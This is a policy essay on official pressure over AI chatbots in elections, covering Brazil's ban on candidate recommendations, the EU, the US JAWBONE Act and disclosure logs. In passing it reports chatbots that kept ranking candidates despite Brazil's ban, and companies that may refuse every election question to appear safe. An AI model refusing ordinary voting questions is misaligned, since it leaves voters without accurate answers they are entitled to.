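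The authorities disagreed about how serious the problem was. Federal prosecutors had agreed in writing to receive ITS Rio's test reports and contact AI providers about any breaches, according to the agreement published by the federal prosecution service (MPF). They later opened a procedure on suspected breaches and asked the court what it had learned in its meetings with the companies, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*. On September 2, the court's disinformation unit told them that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts this assessment with a study of eight chatbots and suggests that the court was too generous.

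The research centre InternetLab found that AI tools had reinforced distrust of the electoral system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). The unit's remark about recommendations didn't address this concern.

The prosecutors' question about the meetings shows that written rules hadn't replaced informal contact. In July the court signed a cooperation agreement with technology companies. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes and only the court's president spoke, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE firma cooperação com big techs e empresas de IA* (2026). That doesn't sound like a negotiation over the wording of answers. But the court would judge any case against these companies, so it had good reason to publish what it told them.

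The court also helped voters directly, without asking a company for anything. In September it launched its own AI tool, which answers questions about voting, excuses for not voting and work at polling stations, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026). ChatGPT, meanwhile, had vote counts from the Associated Press.

Brazilians voted on October 4 and in a runoff on October 25. In the last days of the campaign, a court barred the politicians Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal from publishing false posts before the runoff, with a fine of US$20,000 for each post, according to *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026). The order did not address chatbots. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of how well chatbots obeyed the ban that applied to them during the two rounds.

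### Rules compared with requests

AI companies had seven months' notice of Brazil's ban. The court had held a public hearing on its draft and received 326 suggestions about its campaign rules. But early notice is of limited use when a rule is vague, and a developer reading the Brazilian resolution has to guess what "indirect" favouring means. By contrast, the five secretaries of state who wrote to Elon Musk in 2024 told X which answer was wrong and which website to link to.

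A company can contest a formal order in court. It can refuse an informal request without doing so, unless the request carries an implied threat. A written order at least records what the official demanded and under which law.

Binding rules can work quickly or slowly. A platform in Brazil may have an hour to delete a post, yet most of the chatbots ITS Rio tested were still ranking candidates two months after the ban. The EU took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI reported its user numbers. If a chatbot gets a single deadline wrong, an email from an election office would be quicker than either procedure, provided somebody at the company reads it.

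A published rule is harder to abuse in favour of one politician because it applies to every company and candidate. Missouri's attorney general could single out chatbots that had ranked Trump last, while under Brazil's rule a chatbot would be just as much at fault for ranking Lula first. However, a rule gives its author more power than a letter does. The TSE is responsible for Brazil's elections and also requires platforms to remove unproven claims against the voting machines used in them. An American secretary of state who asked a company to suppress accusations of fraud would have a similar conflict of interest, but couldn't write the rule and then judge the case.

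The main free-speech objection is that Brazil's ban forbids lawful, honest answers that voters want. A voter who cares most about hospitals may reasonably ask which candidate's plans fit that priority, and a friend, newspaper or trade union may answer, but a chatbot may not. In the United States, such a ban would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The court argues that algorithms shouldn't steer people's votes. This argument has some force because a chatbot can lean the same way in millions of private conversations where no opponent can respond. That would justify requiring companies to test for bias and publish the results, but it is a weaker reason to forbid an answer the voter requested.

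Critics had raised similar objections to the court's earlier rules. Federal prosecutors at the Procuradoria-Geral da República challenged the constitutionality of the court's powers to extend removal orders and to suspend accounts that repeatedly publish false claims. Suspending an account also blocks the owner's lawful posts. *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a critique of the 2024 rules, called for legal action to have them declared unconstitutional and for help for local journalists convicted under them. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) saw both important advances and problems in the 2026 rules.

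The EU interferes less directly because the Commission asks companies about risks instead of banning a kind of answer. Companies may still block too much, since refusing every election question is the easiest way to show that they have reduced a risk. A duty to give correct voting dates and link to the election authority would restrict much less speech than blanket refusal or Brazil's ban, and anyone could check whether a chatbot complied.

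## The JAWBONE Act and public records of official contacts

The rules in Brazil and the European Union apply to AI companies, while a bill in the US Senate would apply to federal officials. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act on June 11, 2026. It would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI developers, social media platforms or broadcasters, and would require agencies to log many of their messages, including friendly ones, to those companies.

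The bill's sponsors, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz, criticize different administrations in *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* (2026), from Wyden's office. Cruz accuses the Biden administration of using CISA to pressure technology companies, while Wyden's main example is President Trump threatening cable companies over late-night shows. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on September 16, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The full Senate and the House would still have to pass it.

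### What counts as coercion

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* would prohibit officials from coercing a company, or trying to, in order to bring about a "content action". For an AI system, a content action is adding, altering or removing information the system generates. The bill would therefore cover pressure to add new information to a chatbot's answers, which the Missouri consent decree doesn't cover.

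To coerce means to take a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", to threaten one, or to imply that one is possible. The definition leaves out rewards, so offering a new contract in return for friendlier answers might not qualify. Offering to drop an investigation probably would, because it implies that the investigation will otherwise continue.

The bill lists eight factors for judging whether an official's conduct was coercive. Three come from the courts' own list: the official's tone, the government's authority over the company, and any mention of adverse consequences. The other five are:

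- whether the message was private or public
- whether it included a disclaimer of legal force
- whether it gave the company a useful fact
- whether it was meant to help the company obey existing law
- whether it led the company to act against its own policies

The list leaves out the courts' fourth factor, whether the recipient felt threatened, but it's open-ended, so judges could still consider that factor. Leaving it out makes some sense because companies have reasons to deny that they were afraid.

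The bill gives the factors no weights, and it doesn't specify whether keeping a communication private counts for or against the official. Secrecy presumably counts against them, but public threats can be just as coercive. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, recalls that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, publicly objected to a remark by the television host Jimmy Kimmel. Carr told broadcasters, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way."

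There are three exceptions, and the official has to prove that one applies. They cover lawful investigations and law enforcement that don't violate the First Amendment, actions under a court warrant, and directions about an agency's own use of a system. The third exception would let an agency tell a supplier how the chatbot on the agency's website should answer. It probably wouldn't let the agency demand changes to the model everyone else uses. Such demands are the main worry about Trump's order on "woke AI".

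The first exception originally covered the enforcement of federal or state law. Cruz's substitute version, which the committee adopted, limits it to federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, objected that there are no federal standards for AI, so officials would often have no law to rely on. For example, she said, an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium.

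Cantwell's example overstates the ban, because a plain request isn't coercion under the bill's definition. But the Energy Department also buys AI models and can cancel those contracts over biased answers. A company might reasonably take a polite email from such a customer as a threat, and the employee who sent it couldn't be sure how a judge would read it. Cantwell's proposal to remove the references to communications with AI providers failed by 15 votes to 13. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI, so those provisions may change.

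### Who could sue

The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *The JAWBONE Act*, lists three obstacles that defeat people who sue over jawboning. They can't prove that the company acted because of the government, the officials have often left office by the time a court rules, and officials' messages to companies are secret. The bill would let anyone harmed by a violation seek compensation, legal costs and a court order, even if the company never did what the official wanted. Compensation would still be available after an official had left office, unlike the order against future pressure that the *Murthy* plaintiffs sought.

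Cruz told the committee that the bill would give standing to people who believe officials harmed their speech. That is only partly right, because Congress can create a right to sue but can't waive the constitutional requirement of an actual injury. If a developer ignored a threat, its users lost nothing, and a user's lawsuit would probably fail. The developer might have a claim for what it spent dealing with the threat. If the developer gave in, a user would still have to trace the changed answer to the official.

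The bill makes the evidence easier to get. If the government asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge may first give the plaintiff 30 days to collect evidence relevant to that request, and may extend this once by up to 30 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports the bill, worries that weak claims would reach this stage before a court had tested them. The time limit and the judge's power to refuse should contain the burden of such claims. But a judge might still refuse a voter whose only evidence is a suspicious chatbot answer.

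The Justice Department would defend individual employees who wanted it to, and the government would normally pay any damages. An employee who acted wilfully would lose that protection and have to repay the cost of the defence.

State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, which could encourage friendly lawsuits like the one that ended in the Missouri decree. Cantwell's amendment would have required a judge to find that any consent decree under the Act served the public interest. Her point deserved more support than it got, because an administration could use a settlement to pay its allies once compensation is available.

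### Only federal officials

The bill covers federal agencies and their employees, including contractors and consultants. It doesn't apply to state and local officials, who set most election deadlines and run the elections. It would not have covered the five secretaries of state who wrote to Elon Musk, the California office that reported Rogan O'Handley's tweet, or Andrew Bailey when he wrote to four companies about the ranking of presidents. State attorneys general could sue a federal agency such as CISA under the bill for threatening OpenAI, but the bill would not prohibit them from making such threats themselves.

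The JAWBONE Act would cover only federal officials. The First Amendment would still restrain state officials, and people can already seek damages from them under another federal law, so the bill narrows a gap between state and federal officials. But much of the law on jawboning comes from cases about state and local officials, including Maria Vullo in New York and Sheriff Thomas Dart in Illinois, so the bill leaves out many likely offenders. It probably leaves out members of Congress too, since courts don't usually treat them as officers of the United States.

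The bill would matter most for agencies such as the CDC, CISA and the Election Assistance Commission, which have their own reasons to tell a developer that its chatbot is wrong.

### Three messages about one deadline

Suppose the Act had been in force in October 2026, and a chatbot was telling Arizona voters that they had until November 10 to fix a mismatched ballot signature. The correct deadline was November 8. An employee of the Election Assistance Commission, which has no power over AI companies, could have worded an email to the developer in several ways.

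The first only corrects an error: "Your chatbot gives November 10 as the last day to fix a ballot signature in Arizona. The last day is November 8. The state's official page is linked below."

The second adds a request: "Please correct this and tell us by Friday, October 16, what you have done."

The third replaces the request with a hint: "We would much rather settle this with you than refer it to the Federal Trade Commission." The commission investigates companies for deceiving consumers.

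| Factor in the bill | Bare correction | Request for a reply | Hint at an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Neutral | Polite but pressing | Polite but menacing |
| Federal authority over the company | Sender has none | Sender has none | Sender has none but invokes an agency that does |
| Adverse consequences | None mentioned | None mentioned | A referral |
| Private or public | Private | Private | Private |
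| Disclaimer of legal force | No | No | No |
| Useful factual statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meant to help the company obey the law | No | No | Arguably |
| Company acts against its own policies | No | No | No |

The correction is safe. The employee could make it safer by saying that the message has no legal force and posting it publicly.

The request is very probably lawful too, but including a date can add pressure. Dart's letter to the card companies asked them to name a contact person within a week. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) quotes Judge Richard Posner, who called this "the kicker" because it meant the sheriff would keep pressing them. An Election Assistance Commission employee lacks a sheriff's power, but if the Federal Trade Commission had sent the same request, October 16 could have looked like a legal deadline. An official who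 needs to know before the election whether the answer has changed can ask the chatbot again.

The hint is coercive under the basic definition, because the employee implied a possible referral, which is an unfavourable action. A judge who merely counted factors could miss this, since four of the eight rows are identical for all three messages and a fifth slightly favours the hint. The exception for investigations wouldn't help, because nobody had opened one. It also doesn't matter that November 8 was the right date, because the employee could have sent the same correction without the threat.

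Still, the developer might lose its case. The bill defines "information" as lawful expression protected by the First Amendment, so an official violates the ban only by trying to change protected expression. Whether a chatbot's wrong date qualifies is unsettled. The bill's opening findings state that AI providers have a right to "independent editorial judgement", which shows what the sponsors intended, but Congress can't decide by statute what the First Amendment covers. If Cruz and Wyden want the ban to reliably cover chatbots, they could define "information" to include a system's output whether or not it counts as speech.

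### What would go into the log

The logging duty doesn't have this gap because its broader definition covers any text or other information an AI system distributes. Agencies would have to log a message from a federal official to an AI provider about what its system expresses or might express, or about the provider's policies on the subject. The duty applies even without a threat or a request, so agencies would have to log the bare correction as well as the hint.

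The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for the records. Agencies would then submit new messages at least every 120 days to a portal run by the White House science office. The office would post a description of each message on a searchable public website, which must summarise the message and identify every request for a content action, including implied ones. The office could black out details that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure, but would have to cite the exemption. The leaders of both parties on two congressional committees would see the full records at least once a year.

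The definition covers phone calls and conversations as well as emails. Read literally, though, it includes only "wire, oral, or electronic" communication, which omits letters sent by post. It also covers only what officials tell companies, so Facebook's question about how to "get back to a good place" with the White House would not have appeared in the records, although it revealed more about the pressure than many of the officials' own messages.

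The log would be too slow to help voters during a campaign. An agency could wait until after the November 3 election to submit a message sent after July 6, 2026, and still meet the 120-day limit. The bill sets no deadline for posting the message once it is submitted. A shorter limit in the last months before a federal election would fix this.

It also matters who writes the descriptions. An official could summarise the hint about the Federal Trade Commission as "notified company of an incorrect Arizona deadline", which would be true but would hide the threat. The Cato Institute prefers publishing the messages themselves, with redactions allowed on the same grounds. That is the better design, and it would also save the work of writing descriptions.

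The log would exclude classified material, messages about child sexual abuse images, and messages covered by one of the three exceptions. An official who treats a demand as part of an investigation could therefore avoid both the ban and the public record. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, would check every two years for messages that agencies should have logged but didn't. But the bill sets no penalty for failing to log a message, another weakness the Cato Institute points out.

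A developer could also complain through the website without suing. The science office would have 15 days to pass a valid complaint to the agency's inspector general and to the committee leaders. This might suit companies that don't want a public fight, if they trust the bill's protection against government retaliation.

### Would officials stop sending corrections?

The bill has support from groups that often disagree, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Tax Reform. EFF welcomes the bill partly because the public and the people affected often can't tell what happened when a post disappears. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, told Roll Call that the committee's vote had brought platforms closer to a real legal remedy. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University stresses in *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against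 Government Jawboning* (2026) that officials must remain free to share information and respond to emergencies, which it thinks the bill allows.

Even if the JAWBONE Act allows agencies to correct factual errors, a cautious agency lawyer may advise staff not to contact AI companies at all, since silence can't lead to a lawsuit. Federal agencies reacted this way even before the Supreme Court decided *Murthy*, when they stopped discussing disinformation with social media companies. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for a vaccine recall, a CDC employee who waited a week to report the error could do more harm than one who sent a badly worded email.

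Congress could reduce this risk by adding a safe harbour for messages that only identify an error, cite a source and disclaim legal force. The bill already treats useful facts and disclaimers as relevant factors, but these only help an official after somebody has sued. Stating that such messages aren't coercive would protect simple corrections from the start. The safe harbour would have to exclude messages that accompany a threat made elsewhere, because an official could otherwise email the correction and make the threat by phone.

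Logging emails shouldn't be a serious obstacle. CISA's team forwarded about 200 during the 2020 election. At an assumed 15 minutes each, logging them would have taken 50 hours. Conversations are harder to log because somebody has to remember them and recognise that they count. For example, an employee who mentions a chatbot's mistake to a developer at a conference might have to report it. Agencies only have to make "reasonable efforts" to find such contacts, so they would probably log most emails but miss many conversations.

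The log could also lead officials to use other channels. A federal official who didn't want a message in the public record could ask a state office to send it. The bill covers contractors, which closes part of this loophole, but it wouldn't cover a university group like the Election Integrity Partnership unless the group worked for the government.

Even so, the log is more useful than the ban when officials ask developers to correct chatbots. Lawsuits deal only with threats, but a public record would also address Volokh's concern about routine private requests. Outsiders could see whether an agency mostly sent corrections to dates or had begun to complain about opinions. The record would also protect honest officials, who could point to their messages if accused of censorship. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Government by Raised Eyebrow* calls the bill only a first step and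 argues for further limits on officials' discretion to press platforms about speech.

Senator Eric Schmitt has proposed a harsher measure, which Cruz promised to take up at the committee's next session. According to Roll Call, it would remove a platform's Section 230 protection if the platform made content decisions based on government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. This would punish platforms for acting on accurate reports, even when officials made no threat. For example, a platform that removed a post listing a false polling place after an election official reported it might face lawsuits over its users' posts.

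### Disclosure by the companies

AI companies could publish records of official contacts without waiting for Congress. On June 17, 2026, six days after Cruz and Wyden introduced their bill, 24 civil-society groups wrote to technology executives about the midterms. Their letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), urges platforms that have separate reporting channels for election administrators to publish information about those channels. It also calls on each company to report, before and after the election, what problems it found and what it did about them, broken down by reporting channel, policy violated and language.

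Disclosure by companies would cover state and local officials, whom the JAWBONE Act leaves out. County clerks could learn from it where to report a wrong polling place, and the public would know that the channel existed. The breakdown could also allow removal rates for officials' reports to be compared with those for ordinary users' reports, a comparison that was missing for California's 98 percent rate.

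The letter is weaker on chatbots. It gives user reports and automatic detection as examples of channels, but doesn't explicitly ask for a separate count of government requests. A count alone wouldn't be enough, because 50 corrections of dates and 50 complaints about political answers would produce the same total. The groups also want chatbots to send people to official pages instead of answering questions about when, where and how to vote. That would make most corrections by election offices unnecessary, but voters would also stop getting correct answers from chatbots.

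Many platforms already publish reports on how they enforce their rules, so the request isn't far-fetched. For chatbots, a useful entry would list the office that wrote, the date, the answer the office objected to, the source it supplied and what the company changed. The company could leave out the names of junior staff and delay entries about security problems. State offices could publish the same messages on their own sites. Their emails are usually open to public-records requests, but people have to know the messages exist before they can request them.

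An official may leave a threat out of the government's record because it was improper, and a company may leave it out of its own record because it fears the official. Two separate records would be harder to falsify than one, since an inspector general or a reporter would have reason to ask why a message appeared in only one of them.
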